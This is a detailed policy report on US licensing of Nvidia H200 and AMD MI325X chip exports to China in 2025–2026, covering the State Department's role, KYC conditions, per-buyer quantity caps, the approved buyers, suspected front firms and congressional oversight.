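The Bureau of Arms Control and Nonproliferation (ACN) probably coordinates State's position on H200 licenses. The Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation (ISN) had that job until 2025. According to a GAO study of firearms exports, the State Department's internal manual assigned Commerce license applications to ISN, and USXPORTS automatically sent it those involving national security or regional stability. Crime control cases went to the economic bureau, which often deferred to ISN. According to a 2009 State Department description, an ISN office reviewed exports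 of high-performance computers, the nearest equivalent to AI chips at the time, and represented State on the Operating Committee.

In July 2025, State merged ISN with its arms control bureau to form ACN. Thomas DiNanno (2026), the under secretary who oversees ACN, told senators in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department* that the two old bureaus had often been "at odds with each other". He listed export controls among ACN's duties. The same reorganization created a Bureau of Emerging Threats, which leads State's work on AI-related threats to national security and might reasonably expect a say in license reviews.

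ISN used to ask regional and specialist bureaus for their views before it settled State's position. For a sale to a Chinese cloud company, that could mean consulting officials who work on China, AI and sanctions. They all have to finish within State's 30 days, unless the count is paused.

### Average processing times

BIS took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, up from 60 in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025. BIS noted that the 2025 average was well below the 90-day limit, even though a 43-day government shutdown had slowed reviews late in the year.

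Critics usually compare 2025 with fiscal 2023, when the average was 38 days. The Senate Banking Committee (2026) published a letter in July that used this comparison to argue that BIS had almost stopped functioning after the Commerce Department lost about a fifth of its staff. The official figures support only part of that argument. Most of the increase had happened by 2024, before Trump returned to office. But BIS processed about 20% fewer applications in 2025 than in 2023, so a heavier caseload does not explain the longer average.

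These averages cover about 30,500 applications for all kinds of goods and destinations, and those for chips take longer. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* cites industry data showing that applications to export chips to allies such as Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025.

Applications to sell to China appear to take longer still. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed American technology exporters between January and March 2026. Firms that named China as a primary market reported a median review time of 210 days, compared with 135 days for the others. Only 27 firms answered that question, and those with bad experiences may have been more likely to take part. The survey also did not ask about applications for China separately, so the 210-day median includes those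 firms' applications for other countries.

Several respondents told CSIS that Chinese applications seemed to be stuck at final approval, waiting for policy guidance from the leadership of BIS. If they were right, much of the delay came after State, Defense and Energy had finished their reviews. The US-China Business Council's *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China industry survey* (2026) is consistent with this. Only 30% of its respondents believed that BIS largely or moderately kept to its procedures and timelines, while 47% believed this of the other export control agencies. But exporters deal mainly with BIS and see little of what happens inside the other departments.

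## The State Department's demands and the talks with Nvidia

The bargaining over license conditions became public in early February 2026, when the Financial Times reported that the State Department was pressing for stricter terms. A day later, Reuters reported that Nvidia had not accepted terms the government had proposed. The following week, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that Nvidia would have to accept them.

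### The Financial Times report

On February 3, the Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the discussions, reported that H200 sales to China were still on hold pending a national security review, nearly two months after Trump's announcement. According to Reuters' summary of the story that day, the Commerce Department had completed its analysis, but State wanted stricter conditions to make it harder for China to use the chips against US security interests. Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew whether they could get licenses and on what conditions. Reuters could not immediately verify the story. State and Nvidia did not immediately respond to its requests for comment, which it sent outside business hours.

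The story, as Reuters relayed it, gave the purpose of State's restrictions but did not specify them. It suggests that State was willing to approve the sales on stricter conditions, since a department that wanted to stop them could have recommended denial. BIS sends its own analysis to the other departments with each referral, so Commerce normally finishes its analysis before they begin theirs, and the story therefore does not show that State was late.

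Sen (2026), in *Trump Approved Nvidia's H200 China Chip Sales*, added that AMD was also waiting for licenses. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said on a February 3 earnings call that the company still needed US licenses to ship its MI325X to China. Nvidia's objections to particular terms therefore cannot explain the whole delay, unless AMD had raised similar ones. Sen also wrote that State was conducting a review "before granting licenses", which overstates State's role, because BIS grants the licenses.

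State appears not to have explained its demands publicly, and neither Reuters nor Sen named an official who made them. McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations analyst, told the Financial Times that State's concerns pointed to "real and significant" national security risks. But McGuire had opposed the sales from the beginning, and the comment does not describe State's demands.

China's own conditions also made buyers hesitate. In late January, China approved orders by Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent for 400,000 H200s worth $12 billion to $16 billion, according to HotHardware's *China Shifts Stance On NVIDIA H200 Chip Imports During CEO's Visit*. The approvals carried unspecified conditions, and one source said the companies had not ordered because the terms were too restrictive. Buyers were therefore waiting for both the US and China to settle their terms, and the State Department had a say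 only in the US terms.

### The Reuters report on ByteDance

Freifeld (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump* (Reuters, February 4) that the administration was willing to let ByteDance, which owns TikTok and is one of China's biggest AI companies, buy H200s. The government had said about two weeks earlier that it would approve the license. Nvidia had not accepted the Know Your Customer (KYC) requirement "as now drafted", among other conditions. The requirement was meant to keep the chips from China's military.

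The details about ByteDance came from one unnamed person. Two others confirmed only that Nvidia was negotiating license terms for sales to Chinese companies. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in late January that the license was close to final, which is consistent with the government making an offer at about that time.

The two reports disagree about who was holding up the licenses. The Financial Times described the departments as still arguing among themselves, while Freifeld reported that the government had made an offer and Nvidia had not accepted it. In a longer version of Freifeld's story, The Standard's *Nvidias AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions set by Trump*, a former Commerce official says the departments usually agree on proposed conditions before Commerce sends them to the applicant, and any changes the applicant suggests go back to the departments for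 approval.

If officials followed this order, State had already agreed to some version of the ByteDance terms by late January. Both reports could still be accurate. Nvidia may have asked for changes that State then refused, or State may have settled the ByteDance terms while it pressed for stricter ones in other licenses. The first explanation fits the phrase "as now drafted", which suggests the text was still changing, but no published source confirms it.

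The sources may also have had reasons to blame State, if they wanted the sales to go ahead, or Nvidia, if they wanted strict terms. The official 90-day count stops while an applicant considers conditions, so any estimate of how much delay State caused depends on which of the two was holding up the licenses.

### Lutnick's testimony

Lutnick gave the first on-the-record account at a congressional hearing on February 10, which Alper and Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters in *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*. He testified that the license terms were "very detailed", that they had "been worked out together with the State Department", and that Nvidia "must live with" them. Asked whether he trusted China to follow the restrictions on the chips' use, Lutnick left that judgment to Trump.

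The testimony confirms that State helped write the conditions, a claim that had previously come only from anonymous sources. It also shows that detailed terms existed by February 10 and that Commerce was prepared to defend them in public. The commerce secretary presented the terms as joint work a week after the Financial Times described a dispute between the two departments.

Lutnick did not say which terms State had proposed or whether Commerce had resisted any of them. "Worked out together" could describe State's original demands, a compromise, or Commerce's own draft with small changes. In the remarks that Alper and Lawder reported, he also did not mention the Defense or Energy departments. The terms did not need their active support, since a department's silence counts as no objection.

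An approved license would not prove that all the departments agreed. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, November 2026) summarizes a report by The Information, in which two people said that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had in some cases directed staff to approve H200 exports over other departments' objections. The Information's report concerned "recent months", so it is not evidence about the talks in February.

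The phrase "must live with" is ambiguous too. Lutnick may have meant that the bargaining was over, or only that Nvidia would have to obey the terms once it had a license. Either way, the government could not force Nvidia to accept the terms, and the company could keep negotiating or give up the sale.

Lutnick also testified that the "complex relationship" with China was in the hands of Trump and the secretary of state, and that "we follow their lead". He was answering a question about a different concession, the government's decision to postpone for a year a rule that would have barred shipments of American technology to thousands of Chinese firms. The postponement was part of the trade truce Trump and Xi reached in October 2025. The remark does not show that Secretary of State Marco Rubio dictated the H200 terms, and applying it to the licenses would seem to overstate State's power over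 them.

The State Department had a diplomatic interest in the licenses as well as a security one. Trump hoped to reach an agreement with Xi on H200 exports to nonmilitary companies at their planned spring meeting, and one of Reuters' sources expected some chips to reach China by then. The department could press for strict conditions, but a long public fight over them would have complicated the president's diplomacy.

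### The conditions under discussion

The text of the KYC draft is not public. Tang and Tran, who described the H200 licensing terms that month, wrote that expanded KYC requires the license holder to identify and document "downstream users", meaning those who use the chips after the first buyer. It also restricts resale and re-export and requires measures against unauthorized remote access. These conditions go further than the January rule, which requires only a description of the buyer's procedures.

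Officials were also negotiating over quantity. According to Hawkins and King's early March Bloomberg story, *US considers capping Nvidia H200 chips at 75,000 per Chinese customer*, the administration had set an upper limit of one million H200s for China, far fewer than Nvidia had first proposed but more than many officials wanted. Officials were now considering a second limit of 75,000 chips for each Chinese company, with AMD's MI325 chips counting toward the same total.

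The limit of 75,000 chips per customer would have restricted the largest buyers more than the overall limit of one million. Alibaba and ByteDance had each told Nvidia privately that they wanted more than twice their limit. Together with Tencent, they could have bought 225,000 chips, little more than half of the 400,000 that Beijing had approved for the three companies. At least 14 companies would have had to buy the maximum for sales to reach one million.

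The limit of 75,000 chips per company was meant to stop any one company from building a very large cluster. One million H200s in one place would make one of the world's largest supercomputers, while 75,000 would fill a mid-size data center of about 100 megawatts. OpenAI was planning several sites at least ten times that size. But the limit applies to purchases, so a company that had bought its 75,000 could try to rent more from another Chinese buyer. Officials would need good information about remote users to notice this.

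Another restriction kept the chips out of Chinese companies' data centers abroad. Hawkins and King found that most of the H200 license requests were for use outside China, including one by Alibaba for data centers in Malaysia. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told lawmakers in mid-January that the rules did not allow this. He gave a commercial reason, that Chinese companies should not use the chips "to compete with American hyperscalers", the largest data center operators. The restriction has a security drawback, since American officials could probably inspect a data center in Malaysia more easily than one in China.

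The table lists the main conditions and what each side would have to do to meet them. The ban on military users and the priority for American customers come from the January rule.

| Condition | What it would prevent | What Nvidia would have to do | What the buyer would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict KYC | Military or blacklisted users renting the chips or hiding behind another company | Document who uses the chips | Identify and screen customers, and block unauthorized remote access |
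| Limits on resale and re-export | Chips passing to companies or countries outside the license | Restrict onward sales | Keep the chips or obtain permission to move them |
| No military users | Direct use by the armed forces or military intelligence | Certify that the sale involves none | Turn away military customers |
| 75,000 chips per customer | One company building a very large cluster | Track each buyer's total | Count AMD chips toward the same limit |
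| One million chips for China | A larger increase in the country's computing power | Stop selling at the limit | Compete with other buyers for the remaining chips |
| No use abroad | Chinese cloud companies expanding overseas with H200s | Ship only for use in China | Install the chips at home |
| Priority for American customers | Chinese orders delaying American ones | Certify this with supporting data | Accept later delivery |

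Neither Freifeld nor Hawkins and King attributed any of these conditions to State in particular. Kratsios had announced the restriction on overseas use almost three weeks before the Financial Times story, and BIS had already published the supply requirement. Hawkins and King credited the overall quantity limit to "national security hawks", a group that included people outside State. Judging by timing and purpose, the KYC draft is the most likely to have been a State demand, because it was in dispute at the right time and matches the aim that the Financial Times described.

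### The case for strict KYC

Remote access is the best argument for a strict KYC condition. A Chinese military laboratory could rent H200s from a cloud company without the chips ever leaving the approved data center, so neither customs checks nor a physical count of the chips would detect the violation. The cloud company's customer records might be the only evidence of it.

The standard would determine which users a cloud company could catch. If a military institute rented computing power through a company it had set up under a neutral name, checking that name against the Entity List would not reveal the institute's involvement. Requiring the cloud company to establish who owns and controls each customer might reveal it.

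A civilian company that also works for the military would be harder to detect, because accurate ownership records would not show its military work. The cloud company would have to ask customers about their contracts or learn what they were computing, and customers would resist this. A KYC condition strict enough to cover this case would be much more intrusive than one that required only proof of ownership.

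Even then, the checks would depend on Chinese companies cooperating, and Tang and Tran considered it "structurally very difficult" to verify the intended use of chips inside China.

Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, took the objection further in a letter to Lutnick that Senator Coons's office (2026) published in May. He argued that the Communist Party and the military control private companies so tightly that selling H200s to any company in China is a serious risk. If he is right, screening a cloud company's customers does little to reduce that risk, because it lies with the cloud company itself. Washington had designated, or planned to designate, three of China's four biggest technology companies as Chinese military companies, a label they reject. This supports Coons's concern, because a KYC condition would rely on such companies to keep the chips from the Chinese military.

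Given these objections, KYC cannot be the only safeguard, but the checks should still be strict. Strict KYC can catch careless or poorly disguised evasion, even if a well-organized state effort would probably get past it. The New York Times later reported that the Commerce Department had cleared a Beijing company to assemble H200 servers, although the company had an empty office and ties to a blacklisted firm, according to Times of AI's *NYT* (2026). A visit to the office would have raised questions about that buyer.

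Some officials regarded volume as the most important constraint, according to Hawkins and King. A quantity limit is easier to enforce than KYC because the government can count chips before they leave the United States. It slows the growth of China's total computing power, but a military laboratory might need only a small fraction of one company's 75,000 chips. KYC is meant to keep such a laboratory from using the chips, but it does not slow the commercial AI companies that may lawfully use them.

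### Nvidia's objections

Nvidia described itself as an intermediary between the US government and the customers who would have to comply. "We aren't able to accept or reject license conditions on our own," a spokesperson told Reuters. The company agreed that KYC was important but denied that it was "the issue". It said conditions had to be "commercially practical", or the market would continue to move to foreign alternatives.

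The first part of this reply is partly right, because ByteDance would have to run the checks and Nvidia could not promise that ByteDance would do so. But as the license applicant, Nvidia was more than an intermediary. It could propose changes to the conditions and was negotiating over them with the government.

Nvidia's statement that KYC was not the issue seems to contradict Freifeld's source, but both could be true if Nvidia accepted customer checks in principle and objected to what the draft demanded. By March, according to Hawkins and King, Nvidia was also accusing bureaucrats of undermining Trump's vision and at times arguing that the export conditions were so onerous that they would dissuade Chinese companies from buying at all.

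A Chinese cloud company had good reasons to find strict KYC impractical. It would have to collect sensitive information about its customers for a foreign government, and those customers could move to a competitor that used Chinese chips and asked them for less information. The burden would be smaller for a company that kept the H200s for its own work. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said in November 2025 that when AI chips were scarce, the company put internal use ahead of renting them out. He also said that cloud revenue would have grown faster with more chips, so the customer checks would probably have applied if Tencent had bought a large number of H200s.

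The warning about foreign alternatives depends on whether Chinese buyers had any, and Trump appears to have believed they did. Bloomberg's *Trump’s Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei’s AI Gains* (2025) cited a person familiar with the deliberations who said Trump approved the H200 after concluding that Huawei already sold AI systems of comparable performance. The House Select Committee on China (2025) disputed this in a letter to Lutnick two days later, citing, among other sources, a Reuters story in which Huawei's chief executive said the United States was exaggerating the company's achievements.

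Part of the disagreement arises because some people compare whole systems and others compare individual chips. Huawei can match the performance of an Nvidia system by linking more, weaker processors. That works for one customer but uses more of Huawei's output, which was already far too small to supply the Chinese market. In early 2026, most buyers who rejected the H200 terms could not have replaced those chips with Huawei's.

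Chinese companies could, however, rent Nvidia chips outside China. Alibaba already worked with a Southeast Asian company, Megaspeed, for this purpose. Strict H200 terms might have led such buyers to rent more Nvidia hardware abroad, with no additional sales for Huawei. This weakens Nvidia's argument about foreign competitors, but it also means the terms could push Chinese computing to places the H200 licenses did not cover.

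Beijing's policy is another reason to doubt that American terms were decisive. Nvidia disclosed in its annual report that it had earned only about $60 million from the licenses it received in August 2025 for the H20, a chip Beijing had rejected. Lutnick told senators in April 2026 that the Chinese government had not let companies buy the H200 either, because it wanted their investment to go to domestic industry. Reuters' sources attributed the holdup to disagreements over the terms in both countries, according to The Standard.

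Nvidia's prediction about the market held up better than its explanation. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Chinese-made chips had taken over the market by August, when the first H200s reached China. American conditions and the uncertainty around them gave Chinese companies more reason to look elsewhere. But Alibaba unveiled its own advanced chip while Nvidia was still waiting for a license, and such chips take years to design, so the effort to replace Nvidia had started well before anyone drafted the KYC condition.

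Tom's Hardware reported after the first license approval that Nvidia had received purchase orders from Chinese customers, so at least some buyers did not find the American terms prohibitive. The government may have softened those terms by then.

### What Nvidia accepted

Nvidia does not appear to have announced that it accepted the KYC condition. It disclosed in its annual report that the government had granted a license in February 2026 for "small amounts" of H200s to specific customers in China. According to Bloomberg Law, the company made this public on February 25, three weeks after Freifeld reported the deadlock over ByteDance. Nvidia did not name the customers or disclose any conditions beyond the inspection and the tariff.

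The license shows that Nvidia and the government had agreed on terms for at least one sale, but not which side made concessions. ByteDance may have been among the customers, on the original terms or revised ones, or the license may have covered other buyers while the ByteDance talks continued. The small quantity could have made agreement easier, since officials were risking less.

More is known about the limit on quantity. In May, TrendForce (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies, each allowed to buy up to 75,000 H200s under the license terms. Officials had therefore adopted the limit they were discussing in March, despite Nvidia's complaints and the much larger orders that Alibaba and ByteDance wanted. The advocates of tighter limits largely prevailed on quantity, though no report shows that State proposed this limit.

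In August, James put the allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company and said most of them had to stay outside mainland China. Officials may have raised the limit by then, or either this figure or the earlier one may be wrong. The location requirement is also hard to reconcile with the earlier restriction on use abroad. Hong Kong may be the explanation, because it lies outside the mainland but US export rules treat it as part of China.

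The final wording of the KYC condition is still unclear. When the House Foreign Affairs Committee released license records in November 2026, its announcement covered quantities and buyers but not the customer checks that Nvidia had accepted. The terms reported in May allowed companies to buy through authorized intermediaries, and distributors including Lenovo and Foxconn had received approval. Sales through a distributor put another company between Nvidia and the final user, and the KYC checks would have to cover that company as well.

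## Which licenses were approved and how well buyers were checked

By May 11, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had approved the sale of 879,868 advanced AI chips to companies in China, out of the 3,444,160 that exporters had asked to sell. The figures cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X and come from BIS records that the House Foreign Affairs Committee released on November 19, 2026. The approvals spanned 21 applications, according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), and BIS marked them "Approved, not shipped".

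Readers can use the names and quantities to check whether officials kept to the limits they had discussed in March. It is harder to judge how carefully officials examined the buyers. Most of the evidence on that comes from reporters and from the committee's questioning of Nvidia.

### Who could buy how many

*U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (Mercer, 2026) lists the main buyers. The four AMD licenses total 300,000 chips, which leaves 579,868 for Nvidia.

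| Buyer (with subsidiaries) | Nvidia H200 | AMD MI325X | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 0 | 75,000 |
| DiDi | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou | 0 | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 0 | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0 | 4,000 |
| Others | 307,868 | 0 | 307,868 |
| Total | 579,868 | 300,000 | 879,868 |

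The recurring figure of 75,000 is the limit per customer that officials were considering in March. Hawkins and King had reported in Bloomberg that AMD's chips would count toward the same limit, but Tencent and ByteDance each got 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD. The AMD licenses name wholly owned subsidiaries, Oriental Power Holdings for Tencent and Beijing Zitiao Network Technology for ByteDance.

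Officials may have dropped the combined limit or applied it to each legal entity instead of each corporate group. Either way, the limit became much less of an obstacle to building a very large cluster. An MI325X has about 1.3 times the total processing performance (TPP) of an H200, so Tencent and ByteDance could each buy the equivalent of 174,000 H200s.

DiDi, a ride-hailing company, got permission for as many chips as Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud companies. Officials seem to have set 75,000 chips as a uniform ceiling rather than estimating what each buyer needed.

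AMD's total is hard to reconcile with the January rule's 50% limit. To export 300,000 MI325Xs within that limit, AMD would need to have shipped 600,000 in the United States. Estimates by the think tank CNAS implied that AMD's limit was only about 30,000. AMD may have sold far more chips than CNAS assumed, or officials may have approved applications above the limit despite the presumption of denial.

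All the approved chips had a combined TPP equal to that of about 976,000 H200s. That is just under the limit of one million that officials had set for China, according to Hawkins and King, although it is not clear whether AMD's chips counted toward it.

### One chip in four

BIS approved about a quarter of the chips that exporters had asked to sell. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, took this as a sign of restraint, telling CNBC, "It doesn't sound to me like they're approving everything they got willy nilly" (quoted in Inquisitr, *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China*, 2026).

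The ratio is weak evidence of scrutiny, because much of the reduction came from the limit on quantity. On December 19, 2025, Nvidia applied to sell 445,000 H200s to Tencent, and BIS approved 75,000. BIS also approved 75,000 of the 950,000 chips requested for Alibaba, according to Котов (2026), in *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. BIS accepted both buyers but reduced the quantities, and these two reductions account for nearly half of all the chips it did not approve.

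The total requested may also overstate demand. Котов reports that BIS approved Tencent's request in full, which conflicts with the application for 445,000 unless Nvidia later replaced it with a smaller one. If exporters replaced applications like this, the 3.4 million total would count some demand twice.

In fiscal 2022, officials approved 69.9% of license applications involving China and denied or returned the rest, Shepardson reported for Reuters. The rate is based on applications, so Alibaba's license would count as a full approval even though BIS allowed only 8% of the chips. Readers cannot tell from this rate whether officials were stricter with the H200 than with other goods.

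The number of buyers officials turned away would be a better test of scrutiny. BIS did refuse some applications, and a spokesperson told CNBC that Congress had received information on denials as well as approvals. But news coverage of the release focused on the approvals and the names among them that looked suspicious.

### Buyers on the Pentagon's list

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. Together they received permission for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. McGuire, the Council on Foreign Relations analyst, called this share "astonishing" and said it raised doubts about whether Commerce had "conducted any serious national security review", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne as *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). McGuire spoke of chips "sent to China", but the 31% refers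 to approvals.

The timing of the listings weakens the criticism. Only Tencent was on the Pentagon's list, where it had been since January 2025, when BIS approved its licenses. The Pentagon added Alibaba, Baidu and BYD in February 2026, withdrew that version of the list, and named them again in June. If only Tencent is counted, the share falls to 17%.

Still, officials almost certainly knew the Pentagon's view of the other three companies, which it had published in February. The Pentagon also had a chance to object during the interagency review. Either it did not object, or BIS approved the licenses over its objection.

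The January rule does not disqualify buyers on the list. Officials who approved Tencent could argue that a civilian company had promised to keep the chips from military customers. Their decision then depended on how well Tencent would screen its customers, which strict Know Your Customer (KYC) conditions were meant to address.

### Firms with empty offices

The doubts about smaller companies in the supply chain are more serious, because some of them may not be what they appear. Nvidia's applications repeatedly named Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems. The committee said the involvement of these three firms raised questions about diversion, meaning the transfer of chips to unapproved users. Its chairman, Brian Mast, called Maginfra and New Matrix "fake companies".

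Mast said it would be of "tremendous concern" if BIS had approved sales to them. The New York Times had already reported on November 7 that the Commerce Department had approved New Matrix to assemble H200s into servers. According to Times of AI's summary of the investigation, reporters visited the company's listed address in a Beijing industrial park and found an unfinished shell with wires hanging from the ceiling. The building directory did not include New Matrix, and the property managers had no record of it.

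Chinese corporate records linked two of New Matrix's main owners to companies connected with Wise Road, a private equity firm that Commerce put on the Entity List in 2024. Two analysts told the Times that New Matrix might be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. New Matrix did not respond to the newspaper. In September, the Times had found an apparently unused office at the address of Maginfra, which analysts link to Inspur, a server maker on the Entity List.

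None of this proves that either company diverted chips. The analysts raised only a suspicion, and a young firm may list one address and work at another. But New Matrix was 17 months old in November, so it was about six months old when the first H200 applications went in. Officials had almost no business record to judge it by, which was a good reason to look closely at its premises and owners.

Checking names against the Entity List would have missed the problem, since the suspicious connections were to companies not on it. Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters in July that Commerce had also added no Chinese companies to the list since October 2025. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said this was the longest such gap in more than a decade.

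A stricter KYC condition might not have caught New Matrix either. KYC requires a company to check its customers, but New Matrix was handling the chips itself and was named in Nvidia's applications. BIS was responsible for examining it before approving the license. An ownership search and a visit to the address would have uncovered most of what the reporters found, but BIS rarely makes such visits before issuing a license.

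The exporters' applications gave officials little reason to look harder. Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low" in every application, according to the committee. Exporters have an interest in reporting a low risk, and because the ratings were all the same, they could not help officials decide which buyers to investigate.

The Times reported that Commerce had cleared roughly two dozen Chinese firms to buy or handle H200s. They included Tesla's Shanghai subsidiary and two companies with ownership ties to Chinese military suppliers, Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang. The paper's sources said that Baidu, BYD and Tesla Shanghai each had approval for tens of thousands of chips. BIS had approved only 4,000 for BYD by May, so either BYD's allowance grew later or the sources were imprecise.

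### Who edited the conditions

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Chinese buyers had helped revise the license conditions, according to the committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026). By the committee's account, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent Teter a draft of the national security conditions for H200 sales around early 2026. Teter shared the draft with Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps with Tencent and Baidu. The companies sent back edits, which Teter combined into a single position. At Kessler's request, Teter then joined a call among US government departments to present it.

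This fits Nvidia's statement in February that it could not accept conditions on its own. It also helps explain why the talks were slow, since each change to the draft might have to go to several Chinese companies and back before the departments could agree to it.

There were reasons to consult the buyers. They would have to carry out the customer checks, and a condition that no buyer would accept would end the sale. But the companies could also object to the terms that would restrict them most, and Teter, whose employer wanted the sales, presented their case directly to the government. If State took part in the call, its officials were negotiating against Nvidia and its customers, who had taken a united position.

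The committee's heading for this account, "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write U.S. National Security Conditions", goes further than the evidence it published. Its summary shows that the companies proposed changes, but not which ones officials accepted. The Pentagon's listings of Alibaba and Baidu also did not take lasting effect until June.

Teter also confirmed that Chinese companies had asked Nvidia to use Maginfra and New Matrix as intermediaries. When the committee's questioners cited reports that these might be smuggling fronts, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered. The officials who wanted strict KYC thought it was very important, because the Chinese military could use the chips without their leaving the country.

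Other parts of the interview cast doubt on Nvidia's own checks. In October 2025 Teter told the company to block sales to Megaspeed, the Southeast Asian firm that had worked with Alibaba. But Nvidia may not have told the equipment manufacturers that distribute its products in the region about the block. Since the H200 licenses also allowed sales through distributors, a similar failure could let chips reach a buyer that Nvidia had rejected.

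The Information's sources said that Kessler pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 licenses and in some cases had them approved over other departments' objections. BIS can lawfully approve licenses over such objections through the Operating Committee, whose chair can overrule the other departments. The sources were describing recent months, so their account may not apply to the licenses approved by May.

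### What Commerce, Nvidia and AMD replied

The Commerce Department responded to the release of the records by citing the January rule, which it said "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. Those requirements cover what exporters must certify, so the response does not address the criticism that officials failed to test the certifications. BIS added that its decisions involve consultation among several agencies.

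BIS told the New York Times that it carefully reviews all applications for national security risks. It also said it had imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Penalties may deter violations and more officers may detect them sooner, but both work mainly after the chips have arrived.

Nvidia said the approvals came with "strict conditions and limited volumes" and that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told the Times that "it makes no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology". The risk of such dependence might deter the military from relying on Nvidia chips for equipment it would need in a war. The argument is less persuasive for training AI models, because the military could keep using a finished model after losing access to the chips.

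AMD said it complies with US export laws and has "rigorous processes to ensure compliance across our global operations". It did not explain why it had licenses to sell to subsidiaries of two companies that were already buying up to the limit from Nvidia.

The evidence supports Nvidia's claim about volume better than its claim about strict conditions. The licenses contain quantity limits, though Tencent and ByteDance got twice the limit. There is no comparable evidence of the stricter customer checks that State seems to have sought, and the approval of New Matrix suggests that scrutiny of at least some firms was superficial.

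### How Congress obtained the records

The Export Control Reform Act protects license applications from public disclosure, partly because they contain companies' commercial plans. But the Commerce Department must provide them on request to the chair or senior minority member of a congressional committee responsible for export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023) confirms that the bureau honors such requests.

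The minority can therefore obtain records without the majority's consent. Meeks and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, used this power two weeks after Trump announced the H200 sales. They wrote to Kessler requesting information on the decision by January 12, 2026, and a briefing before BIS approved any H200 license. According to the Office of Congressman Gregory Meeks' *House Foreign Affairs Ranking Member Meeks and Warren Invoke Power Under Statute* (2025), the law allowed them to request applications, approvals, conditions and the evidence behind each decision. At the hearing in July, Kessler said Commerce had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status.

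The law permits a committee to publish the records only when keeping them secret would be contrary to the national interest. Mast described the release as an exercise of the chairman's authority, while Inquisitr reported that committee members had voted for it. By then Jensen Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in a scandal that renewed calls in Washington for a tougher China policy. Republicans probably found the release easier to support than they would have in the spring.

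The committee had also used the power in October 2021, when it released figures on licenses to supply Huawei and SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. Over about five months, BIS had approved 113 licenses worth more than $61 billion for Huawei and 188 worth more than $41 billion for SMIC, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021). Mast called the 2026 release the most detailed in the history of the act.

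The power lets members of Congress see a license but not stop it. In May, Reuters' sources named Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance as approved buyers, according to Shepardson and Freifeld, but the official records did not become public until November.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress intervene before a license takes effect. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in January 2026 by 42 to 2, with one member voting present. The bill would require a license for chips above one threshold of computing power and ban exports of more powerful chips, above a second threshold, to China and other "countries of concern." Meeks said this would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for at least two years.

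The H200 would fall between the two thresholds. Companies could sell weaker chips, such as Nvidia's H20, without a license to buyers that are not on a US blacklist, according to 3DTested's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports*. For the H200 and the MI325X, BIS would still handle the application, but Congress could block the license by passing a joint resolution. Mast compared the procedure to the way Congress reviews sales of military equipment to foreign governments.

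Trump could veto a joint resolution blocking a sale he supported, and Congress would need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override him. The bill might do more by giving members time to examine a license before it took effect. If they had seen New Matrix's name in early 2026, they could have questioned BIS about the company before it received approval.

The White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed the bill and endorsed a social media post that said the bill would handicap Trump in dealing with China. Mast had defended the safeguards in the January rule, but he wrote in reply to Sacks that his advice to Trump was not to sell H200s to China. The committee's Republicans still voted down a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales to China endanger national security.

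Darrell Issa, a California Republican, objected that the bill would turn Congress into a regulator and that "Congress is not a good regulator". He worried that a review at the end of the process could delay chip production, and suggested moving it to the beginning. That would spare manufacturers some uncertainty, but members would then judge an application before State, Defense and Energy had examined the buyer or settled any conditions.

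Pressure for tighter controls grew after the scandal at Nvidia. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* described many Republicans as signaling support for legislation in late November. Supporters had little time, because any bill not enacted before the current Congress ends in January 2027 lapses and would have to be reintroduced.

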